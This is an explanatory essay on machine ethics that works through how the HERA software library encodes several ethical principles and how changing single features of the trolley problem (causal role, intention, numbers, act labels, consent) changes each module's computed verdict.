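# Changing one feature of a dilemma to see which ethical theories change a machine's verdict

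## Programs that judge one dilemma by several ethical theories

Researchers in machine ethics, a field between computer science and moral philosophy, try to build machines that take moral considerations into account when they act or give advice. The field deals with the machine's own decisions, not those of the people who build or use it. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, counted 49 papers describing 48 such machines and started from a 2005 distinction between top-down and bottom-up systems. In a top-down system, the designers write a moral theory into the program. In a bottom-up system, the program learns its standards from examples of human judgment, often by machine learning. Hybrid systems combine the two. A program that applies several theories to the same dilemma must be at least partly top-down, because somebody must write out each theory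 before the program can apply it.

The field is small by the standards of artificial intelligence, but it is active. The *Report on the First International Workshop on Emergent Machine Ethics* traces the field's beginnings in computer science to a 2005 symposium. The workshop, held in Singapore in January 2026, received 23 papers and accepted eleven. Top-down work has also continued in 2026. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) turns one of Kant's moral principles into a logic. In *Moral Rebel Agents*, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) gave five versions of a simulated rescue vehicle the same order to fetch a particular victim. In their illustrative scenario, the utilitarian vehicle turns aside for someone else and misses the assigned victim's deadline, while a version that also honours its commitments fetches the assigned victim first and helps another afterwards.

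Finished systems are rarer than proposals. Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Machine Ethics*, found that logic is the most common tool in top-down work, but that some contributions stop at a formal description or a partial implementation. They also found no accepted method for evaluating the results. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) similarly reports that most of the papers on duty-based ethics in its sample were theoretical analyses.

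### What it means to write a theory as rules

To apply a moral theory, a program needs a case model, which is a formal description of the dilemma. It lists the agent's options, the consequences of each, which events cause which others, what the agent intends, and how good or bad the outcomes are. The program also needs a theory module, which applies one theory to that description. The module contains a condition, and the program checks whether an option meets it, then outputs a verdict on that option, usually "permissible" or "forbidden".

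A module can apply a rule from an ethical theory without including the reasons for it. Kant held that truthfulness is an unconditional duty, even towards a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding, for reasons that philosophers still dispute. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026) reduces this duty to a one-line rule, under which an option violates the duty whenever the speaker asserts something he does not believe. The rule includes none of Kant's reasons, and the program can run without them. The model also leaves out the intention to deceive, using the mismatch between belief and assertion as a stand-in for it.

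A better-known example is HERA ("hybrid ethical reasoning agents"), a software library that Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel presented in 2017 in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*. It contained utilitarianism, the principle of double effect, a do-no-harm principle and a Pareto principle. Later versions added deontological principles.

Utilitarianism is the simplest of these theories to program. The designer assigns a number to every outcome, and the program adds up the numbers for each option. An option is permissible if no available alternative has a higher total. The total doesn't depend on how an outcome comes about or what the agent wanted.

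Deontological theories hold that duties and prohibitions determine whether an action is right. Icard and colleagues program the strict form, in which a good result never excuses breaking a duty or prohibition. Other deontologists allow one duty to outweigh another.

The do-no-harm principle forbids any action that has a negative consequence. *Machine Ethics*, a set of University of Edinburgh teaching slides on HERA, notes that an agent who does nothing always complies, because the principle counts only the harms that an action causes. The principle therefore forbids causing a small harm even to prevent a catastrophe.

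The principle of double effect is less strict. It lets an agent cause harm as an unintended side effect of something good, provided the good is great enough relative to the harm. The agent may not aim at the harm or use it as a means to the good. This is the only principle in the 2017 version for which intention matters.

The Pareto principle compares options item by item instead of by their totals. It forbids an option only if another dominates it, meaning that the other is better in at least one respect and worse in none. If every option spares someone whom the alternatives would harm, all the options are permissible.

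### Why put several theories side by side

Lindner and colleagues wrote that most designers of the time either labelled particular actions as impermissible or had the machine maximise utility. Lindner's team thought that a robot should instead be programmed with several moral views, for three reasons. A plan that several principles accept might be acceptable to more people. Where the principles disagree, the robot can signal uncertainty, hesitate, or ask a human what is right. Designers can also give robots different personalities by giving them different moral views. The team built HERA into a robot called IMMANUEL, which discusses dilemmas with people and can explain, for example, that double effect rules out a lie because the lie uses a bad means. They report that some people became more aware of their own moral standpoint by talking to it.

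The appeal to wider acceptability is weaker than it looks for at least some of the principles in the library. Under HERA's definitions, the Pareto module permits everything the utilitarian module permits, because any option that dominated one with the highest total would have an even higher total, which is impossible. Lindner and colleagues do not remark on this. If the utilitarian module permits an option, the Pareto module's agreement is therefore no further evidence that the option is widely acceptable.

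The appeal to disagreement seems to me the wrong thing to weigh by counting votes at all.

When the principles disagree, the reason matters. A robot that reports "two principles permit this and one forbids it" gives the person beside it little useful information. If it could also name the fact that the disagreement depends on, the person would know what to check.

### The trolley problem, minimal pairs and flips

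The standard test case for such comparisons is the trolley problem, which goes back to the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson. In the switch version, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. A bystander can throw a switch to divert the trolley onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge version, the trolley is again heading for five people, but there is no sidetrack. The bystander stands on a bridge over the track next to a very large man, and can stop the trolley only by pushing him into its path, which will kill him.

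Many people who would throw the switch would not push the man, although either action kills one person and saves five. The doctrine of double effect is one explanation. The death on the sidetrack is a side effect, because the five would be just as safe if that track were empty. The death of the man on the bridge is usually considered a means of saving them, because his body stops the trolley.

A feature is a property of a case that somebody can change, such as whether a death is a means or a side effect. Two cases that differ in exactly one feature form a minimal pair. A flip is a change in a module's verdict on an option between the two cases of a minimal pair.

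By this definition, the switch and footbridge cases are not a minimal pair. In the switch case, the bystander pulls a lever and the single victim is already on a track. In the footbridge case, the bystander pushes the victim, who was standing safely above the track. Any of these differences might explain why someone judges the two cases differently. A closer pair would keep the lever, the tracks and all six people, and change only whether the trolley stops because it hits the one man.

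A program can compare dilemmas only by the features its designer recorded. If a case model has no entry for physical contact, every module that uses the model will treat pushing a person the same as pulling a lever. As a result, the case models for two stories can differ in only one feature even when the stories differ in five.

### Why a table of famous dilemmas is not enough

Lindner and colleagues tested their modules on three dilemmas. One was the switch case. In the second, an overloaded boat will sink with everyone aboard unless the crew throws the biggest person into the sea, which would save the other three. In the third, a care robot tells the elderly Mr. Smith that it will go to the junkyard if it fails to motivate him. This is a lie, but it gets him to exercise and makes him healthier. They reported these verdicts:

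| Option | Utilitarian | Double effect | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the switch | permissible | permissible | permissible |
| Leave the switch | forbidden | not applicable | permissible |
| Throw the biggest person overboard | permissible | permissible | permissible |
| Leave everyone aboard | forbidden | not applicable | forbidden |
| Lie to Mr. Smith | permissible | forbidden | permissible |
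| Do not lie | forbidden | not applicable | permissible |

The table shows that the modules disagree, as intended, but not why. Double effect forbids the lie and permits two killings, but the lie differs from the killings in the kind of harm, the size of the benefit, the presence of deception, and the fact that the same man suffers the harm and enjoys the benefit. A reader with only the verdicts could attribute them to any of these differences. Lindner and colleagues base their explanation on the case model, in which Mr. Smith's false belief is a link in the chain that leads to his health, so the harm is a means.

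The Pareto column has a similar puzzle, since doing nothing is forbidden on the boat and permissible in the other two cases. Suppose the biggest passenger is a strong swimmer who will survive if the boat sinks, and nothing else changes. This alters only the line of the case model that states when he dies. Lindner and colleagues do not report the result, but it can be worked out from HERA's published definitions. The Pareto verdict on leaving everyone aboard changes from forbidden to permissible, because that option now spares someone whom the throw would kill. The utilitarian verdicts do not change, because the throw still totals 2 and doing nothing rises only from −4 to −2. So only the Pareto verdict depended on the fact that the man was going to die anyway.

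Icard and colleagues have published such comparisons using Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which Pablo, a prisoner in the Spanish Civil War, lies to his interrogators about where his comrade Ramon is hiding. They program Kant's view and that of his opponent Benjamin Constant, who thought that we owe the truth only to people who have a right to it. One version of Constant's view excuses a lie to a murderer, and another excuses a lie if the truth would have had worse consequences. In one variant of the story, they replace the interrogators with a friend who is not a murderer by nature but has a private motive to kill Ramon. The verdict based on the listener's character changes from permissible to forbidden, while the version based on consequences still permits the lie and the Kantian module forbids it throughout.

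Their other variant shows how easily one can mistake a disagreement between theories for a flip. They add one fact to the model of the real world, that the interrogators would find "Madrid" a credible answer, and report that expected utility now favours Madrid over the other lie while Constant's view permits both. But the expected-utility module uses only Pablo's beliefs, which the added fact does not change, and it had already singled out Madrid in the original story. On their own definitions, then, the added fact does not flip that module's verdict, and the two theories disagreed both before and after the change.

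### The theory or the code

Lindner and colleagues explain that double effect permits throwing the man off the boat because he would drown in any case, so the throw is not a but-for cause of his death, meaning an event without which he would have lived. If the case is changed so that he can swim, the throw does cause his death, but the verdict under the published formula stays the same, contrary to what their explanation would suggest. This is derived from their definitions and is not a result they report. The formula for a forbidden means tests whether the man's death brings about the rescue, and in the case model the rescue depends only on the throw.

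A defender of double effect might accept the program's verdict of "permissible", since lightening the boat saves the others and the man's death does not. A critic could reply that throwing someone into the sea to die is too close to killing him for this distinction to matter, and that a better formula would have forbidden it. The program cannot settle the disagreement, because its verdict depends on how people described the boat and wrote the rule.

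The same doubt applies to the friend in the Sartre variant. He is not hostile in the story, but the change that Icard and colleagues describe removes only the facts that classify the listener as a murderer, and would leave the facts about his hostility in place. The verdict does flip, but the case model changes less than the story does.

Tolmeijer and colleagues warn that computer scientists who do not consult a philosopher may implement a faulty interpretation of an ethical theory. Icard and colleagues describe their work as an architecture for comparing theories and "not an exhaustive formalization of each". These caveats matter more when someone draws conclusions from a flip, a change in verdict after one feature of the dilemma is changed. A flip is some evidence about what a theory treats as morally relevant if the module implements that theory faithfully. With a crude module, the same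 flip may reflect only a detail of the code, and the verdict alone is not enough to tell which has happened.

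## How a dilemma and a theory are written so that a verdict can be computed

A verdict depends on both the case model and the module's formula, so anyone who wants to know why it changed has to read both. This is practical in HERA because its case models and theory modules are short enough to write out in full, and readers can check the verdicts by hand.

Bentzen, one of HERA's three authors, began with the principle of double effect alone. In 2016 he showed how to determine whether the principle permits an action by checking whether a certain formula is true. HERA treats other principles in the same way. Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues explain in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* that the HERA library uses a single case model for all its modules, and that each module reads only the parts it needs.

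### The causal agency model

HERA represents a dilemma as a causal agency model, a list of six parts written (A, C, F, I, u, W). The parts for the switch case are as follows.

| Part | What it contains | Switch case |
|---|---|---|
| A | The available actions | a1: throw the switch; a2: refrain |
| C | The possible consequences | c1: the one person dies; c2: the five people die |
| F | A structural equation for each consequence, stating when it happens | c1 := a1; c2 := not a1 |
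| I | What the agent intends by each action | for a1: {a1, not c2}; for a2: {a2} |
| u | Utilities, which are numbers for how good or bad things are | c1: −1; c2: −5; not c1: +1; not c2: +5; a1 and a2: 0 |
| W | The options, each making exactly one action true | throw: a1 true, a2 false; refrain: a1 false, a2 true |

Most of these entries come from Lindner and colleagues, who do not state what the bystander intends by refraining or how good or bad the two actions are in themselves. Lindner and Möllney state both for a version of the case with one person on each track, in *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles*.

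Every action and consequence is a variable that is either true or false. The sign ":=" means "is true exactly when", so under the first equation the one person dies exactly when the bystander throws the switch. The program starts with the chosen action and computes its consequences. If the bystander throws the switch, a1 is true, so c1 is true and c2 is false. If he refrains, a1 is false, so c1 is false and c2 is true.

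Longer stories need longer chains of equations. In the case of Mr. Smith, the robot's lie produces a false belief, the belief produces motivation, the motivation produces exercise, and the exercise produces health. Each of the four consequences has an equation that refers to the step before it. The equations must not be circular, because the program would then have no place to start.

The program does not use the meanings of the variable names. Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues (2017), in *Perceived Difficulty of Moral Dilemmas Depends on Their Causal Structure*, describe a pregnant woman who will die if her doctors treat her, and whose triplets will die if they don't. The model has the same two equations as the switch case and differs only in the larger number, which is three instead of five. Many people would want to know more about the woman before deciding, such as what she has asked for,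 but the model has no entry for this.

The utilities give death a negative value and survival a positive one, so each person counts once, whether they live or die. Kuhnert and colleagues concede that survival should arguably have a value of zero, since the people on the track were alive to begin with, but they say that escaping danger intuitively seems good. They add that their findings do not depend on this choice. This is true of the utilitarian and Pareto principles, the two they examine, but not of double effect.

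Lindner and colleagues also restrict which intentions a modeller can list for an action. The list can't contain both a consequence and its negation. It must include the action itself, because the agent acts deliberately, and the action must have some causal influence on every consequence in the list.

### The but-for test

The double effect and do-no-harm modules depend on what an action causes, which the equations alone do not specify. HERA identifies causes with the but-for test. One thing is a but-for cause of another if both are true in the chosen option and the second would have been false had the first been false.

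The program checks the second half of this definition with an intervention. It forces the supposed cause to be false, ignores any equation that would have made it true, and recalculates everything else. In the option where the bystander throws the switch, the one person dies and the five live. If the program forces a1 to be false, the first equation makes c1 false and the second makes c2 true, so the throw is a but-for cause of the one person's death and of the five people's survival.

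Lindner and colleagues define an intervention so that any variable outside it keeps its earlier truth value. Read literally, this means the one person would still be dead after the program undid the throw, and no action would ever cause anything. Their examples make sense only if the program recalculates the later variables. Dennis and Fisher (2024), who work with a re-implementation of HERA called Juno, give a clearer definition in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, where the intervention flips the supposed cause, removes its equation if it has one, and leaves the other equations in force.

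The program applies the same test to consequences to tell a means from a side effect. Suppose the bystander throws the switch but the program forces c1 to be false, so that the one person survives. The equation for c2 refers only to a1, which is still true, so the five are still safe. The death of the one person is therefore not a cause of the rescue. In Mr. Smith's case, if the program removes his false belief but leaves the lie in place, his health disappears too, so the belief counts as a means.

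### Why refraining causes nothing

If the bystander refrains from throwing the switch, a2 is true, a1 is false and the five die. To test whether refraining caused their deaths, the program sets a2 to false. But a2 appears in neither equation and a1 remains false, so the five still die. The program has compared refraining with an odd situation in which the bystander neither throws the switch nor refrains.

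Lindner and colleagues intended this result. They gave refraining its own variable because they wanted a model in which refraining may let harm happen but never directly causes it. They also point out that "not a1" would describe refraining too vaguely in a case with three or more options, since an agent could fail to do a1 by doing something else.

The five deaths do have a but-for cause in the model, which is that a1 is false. If the program makes a1 true, the five survive. But the modules check what the chosen action causes, and the chosen action is a2. The do-no-harm module therefore does not use the information that not throwing the switch leads to five deaths.

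This convention affects the verdicts, even if a modeller regards the alternative as equivalent. If the second equation is instead c2 := a2, the five die when the bystander refrains. The same people live and die in each option as before, because each option makes exactly one of the two actions true, but the causal relations are different. Refraining is now a but-for cause of five deaths, so the do-no-harm module forbids it. Throwing the switch no longer causes the five to survive, because undoing the throw leaves a2 false and the five alive. The throw then has only a bad consequence, so it fails the double effect test. The HERA papers do not discuss this alternative, but the verdicts follow from their definitions.

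### Where the but-for test goes wrong

*On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026) explains that the but-for test fails when something else would have produced the effect had the actual cause been absent. The switch case has no such backup cause, because only the diverted trolley threatens the one person. In the boat case, the biggest passenger would have died anyway when the boat sank, so the test does not count the throw as a cause of that death.

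Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that the computer scientist Joseph Halpern has more elaborate definitions of causation, but say these are not relevant for their purposes. Halpern developed the standard definition with Judea Pearl. Roughly, as *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) summarises the idea, one thing causes another if it is a but-for cause when we hold some further fact fixed. In the boat case, we can hold fixed that the boat stays afloat. The man would then have lived if the crew had not thrown him into the sea, so on this definition the throw does cause his death.

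The difference matters for the do-no-harm module, which the 2017 paper does not apply to the boat. The published equations imply that the module permits the throw if it uses the but-for test and forbids it if it uses the wider definition. I would not treat the first verdict as a finding about the do-no-harm principle, since few people who hold that principle would accept that throwing a man into the sea to drown is harmless because he was already in danger.

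### Utilitarianism and the Pareto principle

The utilitarian module adds up the value of everything that is true in each option, including the fact that certain consequences did not happen, and compares the totals. Throwing the switch gives −1 for the death of the one person and +5 for the survival of the five, a total of 4. Refraining gives +1 for the survival of the one and −5 for the deaths of the five, a total of −4. The module therefore permits throwing the switch and forbids refraining. If survival were worth zero, the totals would be −1 and −5, and the verdicts would be the same.

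The Pareto module forbids only dominated options. For one option to dominate a second, it must meet three requirements:

1. It has every good consequence that the second option has.
2. It has a good consequence that the second option lacks, or it avoids a bad consequence that the second option has.
3. It has no bad consequence that the second option lacks.

Neither throwing the switch nor refraining dominates the other, because each has a good consequence that the other lacks. The five survive if the switch is thrown, and the one person survives if it is not. The module therefore permits both actions. The number of people makes no difference, because the module checks only whether each consequence is good or bad.

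### The deontological and do-no-harm principles

In Lindner and Möllney's deontological module, an action is permissible if it is not bad in itself. The module uses only the action's own utility, which serves as an act label, a moral value that the modeller assigns to the action regardless of its consequences. Throwing the switch and refraining both have a label of 0, so the module permits both.

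According to many textbooks, deontology forbids throwing the switch, as Lindner and Möllney note. Their model would give that verdict if the modeller labelled the throw as negative. They think this label would be justified for someone who regards pulling the lever and causing the death as the same thing. The module has no rule for working out whether an action is a killing, a lie or a broken promise, so its verdict is the modeller's own opinion of the action.

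The case of Mr. Smith shows the same dependence. Lindner and colleagues suggest that the modeller can record what is wrong with the lie by assigning −1 either to the false belief or to the act of lying. They test double effect on both versions, and it forbids the lie in each. The deontological definition came later. Applied to their models, it permits the lie when the −1 is assigned to the false belief and forbids it when the −1 is assigned to the act of lying.

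The do-no-harm module forbids any action that is a but-for cause of a bad consequence. Throwing the switch causes one person's death, so the module forbids it. Refraining causes nothing, so the module permits it, even though five people die. Lindner and Möllney explain the asymmetry by saying that harm counts as caused only when the agent could have avoided it by doing less.

Both definitions depend on the word "bad". The paper mistakenly gives the condition for a bad action or consequence as a utility above zero, which is also its condition for a good one. The condition should be a utility below zero, as all the paper's examples assume. The slip would not change either do-no-harm verdict in the switch case. A program that followed the printed condition would still forbid the throw, but the reason would be that the throw saves five people.

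### The principle of double effect

Lindner and colleagues write the principle as five conditions, all of which an action must meet:

1. The action itself is good or neutral.
2. The agent intends no bad consequence.
3. The agent intends at least one good consequence.
4. No bad consequence is a but-for cause of a good one.
5. The utilities of the action's direct consequences, meaning those that it causes, add up to more than zero.

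The University of Edinburgh slides list only four conditions because they combine the second and third. The fifth condition stands for the traditional requirement of a proportionate reason, which Lindner and colleagues call "proportionally grave reasons". Their formula is less demanding than this phrase suggests, since any total above zero satisfies it.

Throwing the switch meets all five conditions. The act label is 0. The bystander intends the survival of the five, which is good, and does not intend the death of the one. That death is not a but-for cause of the rescue. The direct consequences of the throw add up to −1 + 5 = 4.

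This last sum requires another small correction, because Lindner and colleagues define a direct consequence as a variable that the action causes, but the survival of the five is the negation of a variable. If only variables counted, the total would be −1 and the module would forbid the throw, contrary to the verdict they report. The module must count negations too, and Lindner and Möllney's later definition of causing explicitly allows them.

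The verdict also depends on the value given to survival. If survival is worth zero, the direct consequences of the throw add up to −1, and the bystander no longer intends anything with a positive value. The throw then fails the third and fifth conditions, and the module forbids it. This result follows from the definitions, though neither of the 2017 papers reports it. A value of zero seems a poor reason to condemn the throw, because someone might assign it only out of doubt that survival is a benefit in the strict sense, and that doubt is not an objection to diverting the trolley.

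The fourth condition can produce verdicts that even experienced modellers don't intend. Dennis and Fisher describe a smart home that controls the lights and can start an evacuation. In their example, there is a fire and no daylight. They gave the residents' safety a utility of 10 and the lights being on a utility of −1, because lights consume resources. The residents could leave only if they could see, so the lights were a but-for cause of their safety. That made the lights a bad means to a good end, so the module would not permit the evacuation.

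Dennis and Fisher blame the fourth condition, but the simplified model they print also fails the second, because it lists the lights being on as something the agent intends. They could not agree on a solution at first, but now lean towards treating the use of resources as a separate consequence of the lights being on. This would deal with both problems, since that use would then be an unintended side effect. The example is useful because the trouble came from putting a reasonable number in the wrong place rather than from an unusual view of ethics.

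Refraining is harder to assess, and Lindner and colleagues give two different answers. In their table of results, they mark the principle of double effect as not applicable to refraining, because refraining has no direct consequences. But in the text they say that the principle permits the bystander to refrain, because his intentions are virtuous and the deaths are not part of his plan.

If we apply the formula mechanically, it gives a third answer, that refraining is forbidden. Refraining causes nothing, so the bystander has no good consequence to intend, and the third condition fails. The fifth condition also fails, because it requires the consequences to sum to more than 0, and the sum of no consequences is 0. The modeller could not avoid this by adding a virtuous intention, such as sparing the one person, because in the model an agent can intend only what his action influences.

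"Not applicable" is the most defensible of the three answers, because the principle is about actions that cause harm, and in this model refraining causes none. "Forbidden" would be especially misleading, since it would condemn the bystander for failing to bring about a good result, which the principle is not meant to do.

### The baseline verdicts

The table below gives all ten verdicts on the switch case. Lindner and colleagues report the utilitarian, Pareto and double effect verdicts. The deontological and do-no-harm verdicts come from applying Lindner and Möllney's definitions to the same model. Lindner and Möllney report the same deontological and do-no-harm verdicts for one person on each track, and note that more people on the track would not change them.

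| Module | What decides the verdict | Throw the switch | Refrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Total utility: 4 against −4 | permissible | forbidden |
| Pareto | Neither option dominates the other | permissible | permissible |
| Deontological | Both act labels are 0 | permissible | permissible |
| Do-no-harm | Throwing causes one death; refraining causes nothing | forbidden | permissible |
| Double effect | Throwing meets all five conditions; refraining has no direct consequences | permissible | not applicable |

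## Changing causal role, intention, numbers and consent one at a time

Editing the switch case one feature at a time shows which of the ten baseline verdicts change. The published work on HERA does not include verdicts on these edited cases. The verdicts below are calculated from its definitions, with the corrections explained earlier: "bad" means a utility below zero, and the survival of the five counts as a direct consequence. Each edit starts from the original model, so the changes do not accumulate.

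### A death that stops the trolley

In the baseline, throwing the switch saves the five because the trolley leaves their track. Suppose instead that the sidetrack curves round and rejoins the main track. The diverted trolley would reach the five from the other side, but the body of the one person stops it. The modeller records this by replacing one equation. The five used to die exactly when nobody threw the switch (c2 := not a1), and now they die exactly when the one person lives (c2 := not c1).

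The same people live and die in each option as before. The utilitarian totals are still 4 and −4, neither option dominates the other, both act labels are still 0, and the throw still causes one death. The utilitarian, Pareto, deontological and do-no-harm modules therefore return the same verdicts.

The double-effect module's verdict changes. If the program keeps the throw but forces c1 to be false, the five now die, so the death is a but-for cause of their rescue. The throw still meets the other four conditions, but the module forbids it because the death is a bad means to a good result.

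The new equation doesn't quite match the story, because it implies that the five would also be safe if nobody touched the switch and the one person died of a heart attack. A more accurate equation is c2 := not (a1 and c1), which makes the five safe only if the trolley takes the sidetrack and hits someone. All ten verdicts are the same with either equation.

*Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022) describes a simpler principle that depends on this feature, "do no instrumental harm", which allows harm as a side effect but not as a means to a goal. A module that applied it would permit the baseline throw and forbid this one. Changing the number of people on the track would not change the module's verdict, because the principle does not weigh the harm against the good.

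Whether Kant's ban on treating people merely as means also responds depends on how "treated as a means" is defined. Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, added the ban to HERA with two definitions. On the narrow definition, the agent treats someone as a means if something that affects that person helps to bring about the agent's goal. On the broad definition, it is enough that a direct consequence of the action affects the person. Under both, the action is permissible only if everyone treated as a means gains from one of the agent's goals and none of those goals harms them.

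On the narrow definition, the person on the ordinary sidetrack is not a means, so the module permits throwing the switch. On the curved track, that person's death helps save the five, so the module forbids it. On the broad definition, the module forbids throwing the switch even on the ordinary sidetrack, because the death is a direct consequence and the one person gains nothing from the rescue. Curving the track therefore does not change the verdict. Lindner and Bentzen leave the choice of definition to the modeller, and that choice determines whether causal role appears to affect the Kantian verdict.

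### A bystander who wants the death

In another version of the straight sidetrack case, the bystander has a grudge against the person on the sidetrack. He throws the switch both to save the five and to kill his enemy. The modeller adds c1 to the list of what he intends, which becomes {a1, not c2, c1}. HERA's rules allow this.

Of the five modules, only double effect uses the list of intentions. It now forbids throwing the switch because the bystander intends a bad consequence. The death is still not a means of saving the five, since they would be safe without it.

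The verdict flips just as it does on the curved track, but a different condition causes the change. A feature map should therefore record the failed condition as well as the verdict. HERA makes this easy because Lindner and colleagues designed it to output which conditions of a principle the action meets and which it violates.

Double effect also forbids a bystander with no interest in anyone's fate from pulling the lever. If he pulls it only to see what it does, his list of intentions is just {a1}, so he intends nothing good, although he saves the same five people.

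Double effect may seem absurd if it lets a grudge make it wrong to save five lives. A defender can reply that the bystander should still throw the switch, but for a better reason. The case model cannot represent this advice because it gives each action only one list of intentions. The modeller would have to enter throwing the switch from spite and throwing it to rescue the five as separate actions.

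Changing an agent's intentions can also change a module's verdict. Lindner and Bentzen describe Bob, who gives Alice flowers because Celia will be happy to see Alice pleased. In one model, Bob's goals include Celia's happiness but not Alice's, and the Kantian module forbids the gift because he uses Alice without considering her. The second model differs only in making Alice's happiness a goal too, and the module permits the gift. They add that utilitarianism and double effect would permit the gift even in the first model.

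The grudge and the curved track are separate edits here only because the modeller kept the intentions the same when changing the track. Philosophers disagree about whether someone can rely on a death as a means without intending it, and the definitions do not settle the question.

### One life against one

To model one person on each track, the modeller changes the value of c2 from −5 to −1 and the value of its not happening from +5 to +1. Both entries have to change because, if only the value of the death changed, saving one person would still count as saving five, and no module would change its verdict.

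Throwing the switch now gives −1 + 1 = 0, and refraining gives +1 − 1 = 0. Because the totals are equal, the utilitarian module still permits the throw and now also permits refraining, which it used to forbid. The double effect module used to permit the throw but now forbids it, because the consequences of the throw must add up to more than zero.

The other three modules' verdicts do not change, because none of these modules takes numbers into account. Lindner and Möllney's published verdicts on this version of the case confirm the calculation for the deontological and do-no-harm modules.

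To find the threshold, let n be the number of people on the main track, with one person still on the sidetrack. Throwing the switch gives n − 1 and refraining gives 1 − n.

| People on the main track | Utilitarian: throw | Utilitarian: refrain | Double effect: throw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | permissible | permissible | forbidden |
| 2 | permissible | forbidden | permissible |
| 5 | permissible | forbidden | permissible |

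Both modules' verdicts therefore change between one person and two. If m people stand on the sidetrack instead of one, double effect permits throwing the switch exactly when n is greater than m, and the utilitarian module permits it when n is at least m. They disagree about throwing the switch only when n equals m.

A defender of double effect might well think that saving two people is not a grave enough reason to kill one. HERA's formula accepts any positive total, and a stricter formula would raise the threshold. If survival is worth zero, no number of people on the main track is large enough to make the total positive.

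### An action with a bad label

If the modeller changes the throw's act label from 0 to −1, as Lindner and Möllney suggest, and changes nothing else, deontology forbids the throw, which is the textbook verdict.

The deontological module then forbids the throw, and so does double effect, which requires the action itself to be good or neutral. The utilitarian and Pareto modules compare consequences and do not use the label. If a programmer added the label to the utilitarian total, the throw would still score higher, 3 to −4. Do-no-harm already forbade the throw because of the death.

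Unlike changing the number of people, changing the label from −1 to −1,000 has no effect on the verdicts, and no number of people on the main track can outweigh either label. This captures something about strict deontology, but the flip shows only that the deontological module works as written. If a modeller put the −1 on refraining instead, perhaps because they believe in a duty to rescue, the same module would forbid refraining.

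### A person who would die anyway

Suppose that if the trolley hits the five, it will derail and crush the person on the sidetrack as well. The equation for that person's death changes from c1 := a1 to c1 := a1 or c2. Throwing the switch still kills one person and saves five, but refraining now kills all six.

Do-no-harm now permits throwing the switch. The program tests whether the throw causes the one person's death by checking what happens without the throw. In that case the trolley hits the five, derails and kills the person on the sidetrack anyway, so the throw is not a but-for cause of the death.

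The Pareto module now forbids refraining, which it permitted in the baseline. Refraining no longer has its one advantage, that the person on the sidetrack survives. Throwing the switch saves the five and has no bad consequence that refraining lacks, so it dominates. The utilitarian verdicts stay the same, with totals of 4 for throwing the switch and −6 for refraining.

Double effect still permits the throw, but the sum of direct consequences rises from 4 to 5 because the throw no longer causes the one person's death. Dennis and Fisher restate the condition to count every consequence that holds, whether or not the action causes it. If their sum includes survivals as well as deaths, it stays at 4. The two versions would then give different verdicts if only one person stood on the main track, where the original sum would be 1 and theirs 0.

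Lindner and colleagues used an equation of the same form for the boat, and their published utilitarian, Pareto and double effect verdicts match those calculated here. The do-no-harm verdict flips because the but-for test handles backup causes poorly. Lindner and Bentzen acknowledge this problem and illustrate it with a harsher example, in which someone shoots a person already dying of poison. Under that test, the shot does not count as a cause of death, so a do-no-harm module would permit the shooting too.

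A modeller could also try to write "the person dies whichever action the bystander chooses" as c1 := a1 or a2. The outcomes would be the same, but undoing either action would now save the person, so each action would cause the death. The do-no-harm principle would still forbid the throw, and would now also forbid refraining. HERA's convention rules out this equation because the variable for refraining may never appear in an equation.

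### Three ways to write consent

Suppose the person on the sidetrack sees what is happening and shouts to the bystander to throw the switch. Many people would think this consent matters a great deal, but the case model has no variable for it. Lindner and colleagues list as a limitation that their models do not explicitly contain agents, so nobody in the model could consent. Lindner and Bentzen later added a list of the people involved and a record of who gains or loses, but no record of what anyone has agreed to.

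A modeller who wants to include consent has to express it through existing entries or add a new consequence. The modeller can do this in at least three reasonable ways, which give different results.

One way to represent consent is to assume that death does not harm someone who has agreed to it, which changes the value of c1 from −1 to 0. The do-no-harm module now permits the throw, because the throw no longer causes anything bad. The verdicts of the other four modules stay the same.

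Lindner and Möllney built a program that extracts the reasons for a verdict, and its output explains this flip. In their version with one person on each track, do-no-harm forbids pulling the lever because the death is bad and pulling causes it. Both facts are necessary, so removing either lifts the ban. Pulling doesn't cause the death if the person would have died anyway. If the modeller represents consent by giving the death a value of zero, pulling still causes the death, but the death isn't bad.

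It is odd, though, to give the volunteer's death a value of 0 and leave the volunteer's survival at +1. If the modeller sets both to 0, refraining loses its only advantage, so throwing the switch dominates it and the Pareto module forbids refraining. The flips are then the same as for the person who would die anyway, so they can't be used to tell whether the person on the sidetrack had agreed to die or was doomed.

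Lindner and colleagues compared models that differ in the value of one consequence, although they did so to study uncertainty. In their example, a robot does not know whether it should kill three people or bake them a cake. Killing is bad in two of the models, which differ only in whether a cake is worth −1 or +1. Double effect permits baking the cake only when the cake is good. The Pareto principle permits the killing when the cake is bad, because each option then has a bad consequence that the other lacks, but forbids it when the cake is good. The utilitarian module favours the cake in both models.

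The second encoding treats the death as equally bad whether or not the person agrees, and records the wrong of overriding someone's will as a separate consequence. Without consent, the model contains c3 := a1 with a value of −1, and not overriding anyone is worth 0. With consent, c3 disappears and the total for the throw rises from 3 to 4. This changes no module's verdict. The total is above −4 in both cases, and do-no-harm forbids the throw with or without consent because of the death.

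That result depends on the value of c3, overriding the person's will. If it is −4 or lower, the total value of the consequences of a throw without consent is no longer positive, so double effect forbids the throw and consent changes the verdict. The utilitarian module's verdict changes only at −8 or lower. With n people on the main track, these thresholds become −(n − 1) and −(2n − 2), so a value that makes consent decisive for a small group can make no difference for a larger one.

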